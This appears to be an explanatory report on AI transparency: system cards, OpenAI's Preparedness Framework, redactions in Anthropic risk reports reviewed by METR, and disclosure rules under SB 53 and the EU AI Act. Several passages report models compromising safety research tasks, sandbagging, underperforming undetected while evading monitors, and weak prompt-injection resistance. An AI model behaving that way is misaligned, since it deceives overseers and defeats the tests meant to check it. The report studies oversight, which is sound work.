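The answers on testing show how vendors can benefit from being vague. The vendor of an office chatbot wrote that it "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests", and scored 1. Another chatbot vendor reported a precision of 79.5 percent against a target of 90 percent, and scored 2. A hurried buyer might well prefer "high accuracy" to 79.5 percent, much as the trusting readers in the Munich experiment guessed too high when they saw a vague range. Other vendors used the question about performance to promote their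 products, and one reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time".

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people at vendors and public agencies, who gave several reasons for thin answers. Vendors worried that competitors could use public records requests to obtain what they wrote. Many had built their product on another company's model and had no way of knowing what data it was trained on. Some saw the form mainly as marketing. Confidentiality, real uncertainty and self-interest therefore all lead to similar sentences in the same free-text box, and the researchers avoided inferring any vendor's intentions from the text. Their sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because the companies in it had volunteered for a disclosure scheme.

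The coalition's own reviewers mostly check whether a form is complete, and the street-camera company's form was. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies treat the form as the start of a conversation and ask about whatever is missing. A city can insist on answers before it signs a contract, which someone who downloads a free model from Hugging Face usually can't do.

### Why system cards are hard to compare

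The largest AI companies publish far more about their models than most developers on Hugging Face, so their readers have too much to read rather than too little. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's archive entry for the document, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

These companies share no template. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists what each one publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for new models, and Google relies on shorter model cards plus separate safety documents. Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes" for its products, and Meta has used the name "system card" for 22 explanations of how Facebook and Instagram rank content. Mamirov and colleagues attribute the variety to voluntary disclosure and to overlapping proposals,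 none of which has become standard. Companies also have little reason to adopt a format that would make it easy to see where a rival did better.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi asked whether an outsider could trace each safety claim back to a test result, through the threshold the company applied and the safeguards it added. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model did fairly well because it separated the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro stated that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but readers had to open a separate report to learn what those levels were. Samadi also warns that readers may remember a summary label without the reason for it. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as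 medium because the model scored medium on persuasion. He doesn't recommend longer documents, since length can make the reasoning harder to follow.

Even readers who find the right page may be unable to check its claims. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software and others need very large computing budgets or settings that the company doesn't offer to the public. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data, although it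 had stopped publishing some details it used to give. Concerns like these motivate proposals for reporting standards, such as *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026).

### Findings "buried" in a system card

Critics often accuse companies of burying bad news in system cards. They may mean that a company published a fact where few people would look, or that it never published the fact. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card prompted two such complaints.

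The louder complaint was about a hidden safeguard. When users asked Fable 5 for help with certain cybersecurity or biology tasks, Anthropic passed the request to a weaker model and told them so. The launch post explained this but left out another safeguard, which was described in section 1.5 of the system card. If a request concerned the development of frontier AI models, Anthropic would make Fable's answer less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt, and this would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Researchers and developers were furious. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic switched to the visible method within 48 hours. Anthropic then revised the card and added a list of the changes, so later readers can see that section 1.5 used to describe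 something else.

Anthropic made this safeguard hard to find but did disclose it. The card described the safeguard's purpose, methods and estimated reach, and outsiders found the passage soon enough to force a change within days. Users had a stronger grievance about their own conversations, because they could not tell whether an answer was poor because Anthropic had weakened it or because Fable had done badly, and even a clearer card could not have settled that.

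Simula's reviewers also complained about how Anthropic reported safety results that had got worse. Anthropic's launch post described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. The card also contained results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. By Simula's account, the institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in its input) and at handling conversations about self-harm. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic had reported these declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and they saw similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

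Here too, the reviewers learned the facts from Anthropic's own card. The headline and the sevenfold increase may both be accurate, because an overall score combines many behaviours and one can rise sharply from a low base without moving the total much. Simula's summary gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether the model went from 1 percent to 7 or from 10 percent to 70. The criticism of emphasis still seems fair, because people who read only the launch post would have thought nothing important had got worse, and far more people read a launch post than a 319-page card.

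Anthropic has since put bad news nearer the front. In the opening summary of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low, and explains that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 shows how to report test conditions plainly. According to *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital about that summer's incidents, Anthropic stated next to the results of each cybersecurity test that it had switched off the model's safeguards. The results therefore measure what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. Repeating the condition takes one sentence per test, and anyone who looks up a single result will see it.

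## Risks without thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

A system card rates a model only on the risks that its developer chose beforehand in its frontier safety framework. For some risks, the framework sets a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop work. The developer names other risks but only studies them, and it handles the rest under other company policies or leaves them out.

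OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because OpenAI explains how it sorted the risks and why it moved some of them. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework, but version 2 still appears to have been in force that November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assessed the same three "tracked" categories.

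| Group | Risks | OpenAI's duties under the framework | What OpenAI promises to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Test each covered model and apply set safeguards at two thresholds, High and Critical | Test results for each category and the reasons for release |
| Research | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | Work out how the harm could happen and how to measure the capability | Summaries of findings "where feasible" |
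| Outside the framework | Persuasion | None | Nothing |

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Autonomous replication and adaptation means that a model can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running.

### What a threshold commits OpenAI to

OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five criteria. The AI capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

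A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineering assistant, but OpenAI must then only protect it against theft. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

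Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. He also worried about where it had set the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. The Critical entries are in effect blank fields with a cautious default, because OpenAI is supposed to stop until it fills them in.

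That default came up in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which took additional computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that being monitored. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet stricter security rules, while others that already met them went ahead. An incident involving Hugging Face had prompted some of these measures, so they can't all be attributed to the threshold, but the threshold gave outsiders a published standard to hold the company to. OpenAI released the model in September and rated it Critical.

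Version 2 also removed some information about models below the thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer distinguish "low" from "medium" risk. OpenAI said these levels had played no practical part in its work. But a model just short of High now gets the same rating as one far below it, and readers have to check the individual test results to tell them apart.

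### What the research group requires

OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each research category. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI should require a report on its safeguards against misalignment, and the case for those safeguards must hold up against any ability the model has to undermine them. If a model sandbags, OpenAI should find a way to test it properly or assume the best result it might have achieved. For autonomous replication, the response is to make it a tracked category, but OpenAI does not specify how capable a model must be before that happens.

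OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has about 33 pages on tests in the three tracked categories and about three on research categories. Only two of the five research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, have their own headings. OpenAI may still have tested for the others, since parts of the cybersecurity and alignment sections are relevant to autonomy.

The sandbagging results suggest why a threshold would be hard to set. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.6 a reason to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not fall, which is reassuring. But the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI warned that this drop could mean the newer model was less aware of being tested, or that its awareness was harder to see. A company can't sensibly set a limit on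 this rate without knowing whether a lower rate is better.

The weaker duties for research categories matter because some of these categories affect the reliability of test results in the tracked categories. A capability test can rule out a High rating only if the model tries its best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform without being detected. That finding also affects how far the biology and cybersecurity scores can be trusted, although it belongs to a category with no threshold.

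### How persuasion left the framework

Persuasion was one of the tracked categories in the 2023 version, which allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. GPT-4o scored medium on persuasion, one level below a score that would have blocked its release.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category and recorded the change in the framework's change log. In a box on changes to the tracked categories, it argued that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and do not fit the criteria for a framework limited to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists what would apply instead: the Model Spec (the company's document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

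Critics objected at once. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution told Fortune that the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that detected political deepfakes, said it was a mistake to downgrade persuasion while language models were becoming more persuasive.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for relying on monitoring to catch influence operations. An operation can consist of thousands of messages that are each harmless, and its effect depends on who sends and reads them. A test before release can't reproduce that, but investigators can look for coordinated accounts. Testing is still useful alongside monitoring, and OpenAI does both for cyberattacks. A persuasion test could at least show whether a new model was much better at changing people's minds than the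 last.

The removal of persuasion also depends heavily on the definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, injuries and financial losses. An election swung by AI-written propaganda does not clearly fit that definition. OpenAI referred to the definition but did not otherwise explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It also did not make persuasion a research category, although those categories are for risks that fail the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". The removal therefore implies either that persuasion could not contribute to such harm or, as OpenAI mainly argued, that other policies deal with it well enough.

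In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework and set a threshold for it, which it calls a "critical capability level". Anthropic acknowledged in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Under both frameworks, a risk outside the named categories had no threshold unless the company chose to write one.

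### The EU's procedure for risks that nobody has listed

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice limits that choice. Companies can sign the Code, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, names four "systemic" risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

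Signatories must also look for other risks, in three steps:

1. They list risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must take account of incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and information from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies.
2. They analyse each candidate, including how the harm would arise and features such as how fast it would spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
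3. They decide which candidates are systemic risks of this model.

A risk that passes the third step gets much the same treatment as the four named risks. The signatory must develop scenarios for it, analyse it and set criteria for how much of it is acceptable. These criteria must include measurable tiers for the named risks, but a signatory may use different criteria for another risk if tiers don't suit it. The Code's residual category is unusual because signatories have to search for risks to put in it.

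OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the Code and California's law on frontier AI, offers some evidence of how a signatory has used the procedure. It describes a "holistic" assessment that draws on OpenAI's own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments, then names the same four risk categories as the Code. It lists no candidate risks that OpenAI considered and rejected, so the public can't tell whether the search found nothing else or was a formality. The AI Office may know more, because signatories must describe the process in their reports to it.

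The Code brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines to include influence operations and election interference. The governance framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet it has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency" and again prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

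The lack of tiers in the public summary is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for them. OpenAI published three tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the gap. The subject also wasn't entirely new to the company, which had rated GPT-4o on persuasion two years earlier. OpenAI could answer that those early tests measured how convincing a text was and revealed little about whether a model could swing an election. If so, the missing tiers reflect a real measurement problem, but explaining what was wrong with the old scale would have been more informative than citing "nascency".

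### Whether a weaker group hides a risk

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a company openly recording that it lacks a good measure of a risk. OpenAI moved them to its research categories because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It did not play down the danger, and it promised to consult US national security officials. Readers of the framework can see that the measure is missing because of both real uncertainty and justified confidentiality.

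Readers could miss a gap in OpenAI's governance framework, which puts nuclear and radiological risks under the heading "CBRN". The second tier's threshold refers only to "known biological or chemical threats", and the third tier's covers only biological ones. OpenAI explains above the tiers that it is still developing its nuclear threat models, but someone who saw only a CBRN rating might assume that it included a nuclear test.

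OpenAI's treatment of autonomy also reflects real uncertainty. Its 2023 framework tracked autonomy as a single category, which OpenAI split into three in 2025. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research categories because it thought their threat models were not mature enough. The ambiguous results on test awareness make that kind of explanation believable for research categories in general.

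Persuasion fits neither description well. OpenAI announced the removal and gave reasons, and no public evidence suggests that it was hiding a bad test result. But in 2025 it argued that the harm fell outside its definition and belonged to other policies, not that persuasion was impossible to measure. It described the field as too new only a year later, when the Code required it to cover manipulation. Readers lost a regular public score and a rule that could have stopped a release. The contents list of the GPT-5.6 card has no heading for persuasion or manipulation, so readers can't check whether models have become more persuasive since GPT-4o.

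A risk in the research group can return to the tracked group. OpenAI promises to review the research categories "periodically", but gives no deadline and no stated test for promotion. By November 2026, 19 months after OpenAI created the research group, none of its five categories had been promoted. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then rated its newest flagship model Critical for cybersecurity and High in both other tracked categories.

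## Redacted passages in Anthropic's risk reports and what outside reviewers saw

Anthropic has published risk reports on its models since October 2025. It cuts some passages from the public version and gives a fuller version to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. METR then publishes a review, which often covers whether the cuts were reasonable. Readers of Tesla's redacted crash narratives had no comparable review from someone who had seen the missing text.

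In its early reviews, METR found that Anthropic's redactions made little difference to its conclusions, but by autumn 2026 the withheld material mattered much more.

### The pilot report of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The public version left out technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and conducts internal research, and of how one model differs from the next. Anthropic said that some of these details could help people misuse AI and that others were commercially sensitive. It marked each cut where it occurred.

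METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four tests to the redactions: how much Anthropic had removed and of what kind, whether the stated reasons were correct, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether any redaction affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report. METR accepted all of the redactions.

The only redactions material to METR's assessment concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this information for the public. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training scale that allows for better algorithms, but it kept the estimate secret. METR relied on redacted information, which readers could not check, when it agreed that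 Opus 4.1 was also low-risk. METR had to trust Anthropic's compute estimate because it could not directly verify it.

METR also found a mistake unrelated to redaction. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties can make a model's written reasoning look more innocent than it is. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. The public can read METR's list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

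### Five passages in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has five redactions. Anthropic said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Its technical employees could read the full text, and it asked an internal stress-testing team and outside reviewers to comment on the redactions.

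Each of the five redactions has a footnote giving a reason, which is "intellectual property protection" for four and "public safety reasons" for one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) corrected two of these labels. One of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

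METR also learned useful things by asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for anything that might reward seeking power. The public report excluded "a small minority" of tasks on which the scan had failed. Anthropic told METR that the figure was 4 percent, and that staff had checked those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. Anthropic also said that one experiment on covert behaviour had methodological problems, so the model was probably less capable of it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

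Anthropic had never put any of this in the report, so there was nothing to redact. A redaction mark tells readers that text was removed, but they have no similar sign for facts that the draft never contained. Readers know about the 4 percent only because METR published it. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included in the report what it shared privately.

A summary can also omit information that the company has published elsewhere. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 staff surveyed believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

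### The section on automated research

Also in February 2026, Anthropic published a broader risk report covering several kinds of catastrophic risk. One entry in its table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so the public can't see even the appendix's title.

In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research and development, which covers the danger of AI taking over research from people. METR mainly criticized evidence that anyone could read. It thought the staff survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to show much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, based on the report alone, it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

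Outside review was useful here even though the redactions were not among METR's main complaints. Anyone could have criticised the survey, but METR could compare it with its own test results.

### The incident that Anthropic redacted in full

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the period up to 15 July, includes Claude's review of its misalignment section. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

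Claude's review called the section candid and largely faithful but said one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about model alignment. The review argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

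Readers know that the incident happened and may be important, but not what a model did, how serious it was or how Anthropic found out. A more abstract version might have described the type of behaviour, the harm and the fix without naming the systems involved. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth saying more about the overly reassuring part and the data failures. The Next Web reports no similar regret about the redacted incident.

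Claude's opinion is unusual evidence, and its review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest in a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. That conflict would more likely make the review too kind than too harsh, so its criticism deserves more weight than its praise. But Claude may have been better able to judge what the incident revealed about alignment than what a published account would reveal to an attacker or a competitor, so its claim that an abstracted version was possible is the weaker part of its argument.

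Anthropic seems unlikely to have made the redactions to conceal something, since it asked for the criticism and published it. The company may have had a good reason to protect some details but still cut more than it needed to. Outsiders can't check this, because a full redaction gives them no way to judge how much of the text was sensitive.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a broader version of this problem in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, and found Anthropic's 186-page report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

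Anthropic did disclose a serious failure in the same report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors had some 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its February report had not mentioned the gap, because the company had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, so an outside reviewer who read the unredacted version would not have found the problem there either. Anthropic has now raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low.

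### Withheld examples of weak monitoring

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

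Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of how its staff use its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this finding on examples in the internal report that the public version left out. The monitoring relies partly on automated systems that search records of past sessions for misbehaviour. The public report has an appendix of several pages on this monitoring and how Anthropic tests it.

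This differs from METR's finding about Opus 4.6, where the missing passages would have told the public little. The October examples would have changed a reader's view in a direction unfavourable to Anthropic. Even a careful reader would have had trouble correcting for their omission, because a long appendix with test results looks complete. From METR's review, the public can learn the direction of the error but not its size, or whether the examples include the incident that Claude's review mentioned.

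Keeping such examples secret can be reasonable, since describing what monitors miss could help people or future models get past them. But Anthropic could have withheld the examples and still said that its monitoring was weaker than the published results implied. Readers who see only the more favourable part of the evidence need at least that warning.

### California's rule on redactions

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows developers to redact the documents it requires them to publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it in the published version, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

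To meet the duty to describe a redaction's character, a developer must say what kind of information it removed, not just why. A footnote that reads "intellectual property protection" gives a justification, but a reader can't tell whether the missing text concerns training methods, test results or an accident. "One incident during internal use, removed for security reasons" would give both the character and the justification. "[Appendix redacted]" alone gives neither, although a developer can include the explanation elsewhere in the document.

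SB 53 is also narrower in one respect than Anthropic's own policy. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, whereas Anthropic's policy allows them for any commercially sensitive information, after weighing the public benefit of disclosure. Many commercially sensitive facts would qualify as trade secrets, which are legally defined as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner tries to protect. Redacting an embarrassing test result would be harder to justify on that ground.

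The rule is a limited check on risk reports. It applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, such as its safety framework and the transparency report for a new model, so it may not cover everything in a voluntary report. It does not require an outsider to confirm that a redaction was necessary. It also does not cover a developer's redactions to someone else's document. When Anthropic redacts a METR review, their agreement determines what METR can tell the public.

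### Who controls the reviewer's text

Developers have strong reasons to redact some kinds of information. Details of security systems can help thieves, and knowledge about dangerous capabilities can help people who want to misuse them. Redacting trade secrets can also serve safety, if publishing a research method would speed up competitors who take fewer precautions. If redactions were banned, staff might leave sensitive facts out of the report altogether, and then METR would not see them either.

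Private review lets at least one outsider, METR, see the redacted facts. But METR reads them under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic checks METR's reviews before publication. These terms have changed over time.

| METR's review | Could Anthropic block publication? | Effect of Anthropic's check |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | METR understood the check as a search for leaks, not an approval of its conclusions | No changes |
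| Opus 4.6 report, early 2026 | Yes | METR made one minor point less revealing |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Yes | Minor wording changes and no redactions |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | No, under the terms announced in October | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic let METR say publicly that its Opus 4.6 review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because readers would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

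Anthropic announced terms for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access to its systems much like that of employees. Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that this raises questions about independence and transparency. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

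OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may not hide anything permanently, but a warning about a model is less useful after the model's release.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on closer access to Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even if each redaction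 was narrow, together they removed most of what an outsider would need to check METR's reasoning.

This matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. With the Opus 4.6 report, a reader could accept METR's word that five short passages were unimportant. METR and Anthropic's disagreement in November was more consequential. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Other researchers can't settle the question without the redacted evidence.

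METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected, but readers can still see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states more briefly that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

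How far readers can trust a reviewer's account of the missing evidence depends on the reviewer's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while METR needs the company's consent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

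METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it protects Anthropic. METR called the misalignment evidence inadequate while Anthropic could still block the review, and Anthropic left the criticism in. But this was one occasion, and it doesn't give METR a right to do another review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not requested one when the August report appeared.

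## Training-data summaries under the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) to publish a summary of its training content on an official template. Anthropic can choose the layout of its risk reports, but it has to use the EU's template for this summary. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The European AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

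The largest companies have been at least as vague under the template's headings that specify what they should disclose as under "Other sources of data", its last, catch-all heading for data sources.

### What companies must disclose in the EU

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summaries should help copyright holders and people whose personal data was used to train a model enforce their rights. They should also help researchers look for a model's limitations and businesses check how diverse its data is.

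The template has three parts. In the first, the company identifies itself and the model, and ticks a range for the amount of each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. In the second, the company describes its data sources under six headings. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

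| Data source | Yes or no | List | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Publicly available datasets | Used any? | Large datasets, with links | General description of the rest |
| 2.2 Private datasets from third parties | Licensed any? Obtained any others? | Main unlicensed datasets, if publicly known | General description of unlicensed datasets that are not publicly known |
| 2.3 Data crawled from websites | Used crawlers? | Crawler names; most relevant domains | Crawlers' purposes and behaviour; types of content and site |
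| 2.4 User data | From the model? From other products? | None | General description of the products |
| 2.5 Synthetic data (made by AI models) | Created any? | General-purpose models used, if on the market | Information about other models used |
| 2.6 Other sources | Used any? | None | Description of the sources and data |

The rule on crawled domains is the most specific in the template. A company must list the top 10 percent of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the size of the content taken from each, and the list must represent all the types of media it collected. Each entry must identify a site, such as "example.com". Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A large company that trained on pages from 2 million domains would list 200,000, and a small one with the same crawl would list 1,000. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement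 for AI models sparks confusion*, from the news service MLex, reported that companies found the scope of this rule unclear.

The list covers only what the company crawled or had others crawl for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a company can name and link to the archive without listing any of the sites in it. A public dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the company used. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens.

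The European Commission set the level of detail for each source with trade secrets in mind. Companies say very little about licensed data, because the copyright holders already know about it from the contracts they signed. Companies don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources or list individual works. The Commission also considered confidentiality in the domain rule and decided that a partial list was a fair balance. For sites below the cut-off, it recommends that companies tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a site, but companies can refuse.

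Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed its own template, welcomed the categories but not the level of detail. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for replacing precise dataset sizes with broad ranges. The summaries published since then support this criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic both tick the open-ended range "more than 10 trillion tokens" for their recent flagship models. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked the same box for Apertus 1.5, but also gave the figure, 17 trillion, in the optional space beside it. A structured field can be as uninformative as a vague sentence if all the developers readers want to compare fall in the same range.

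### How researchers grade the summaries

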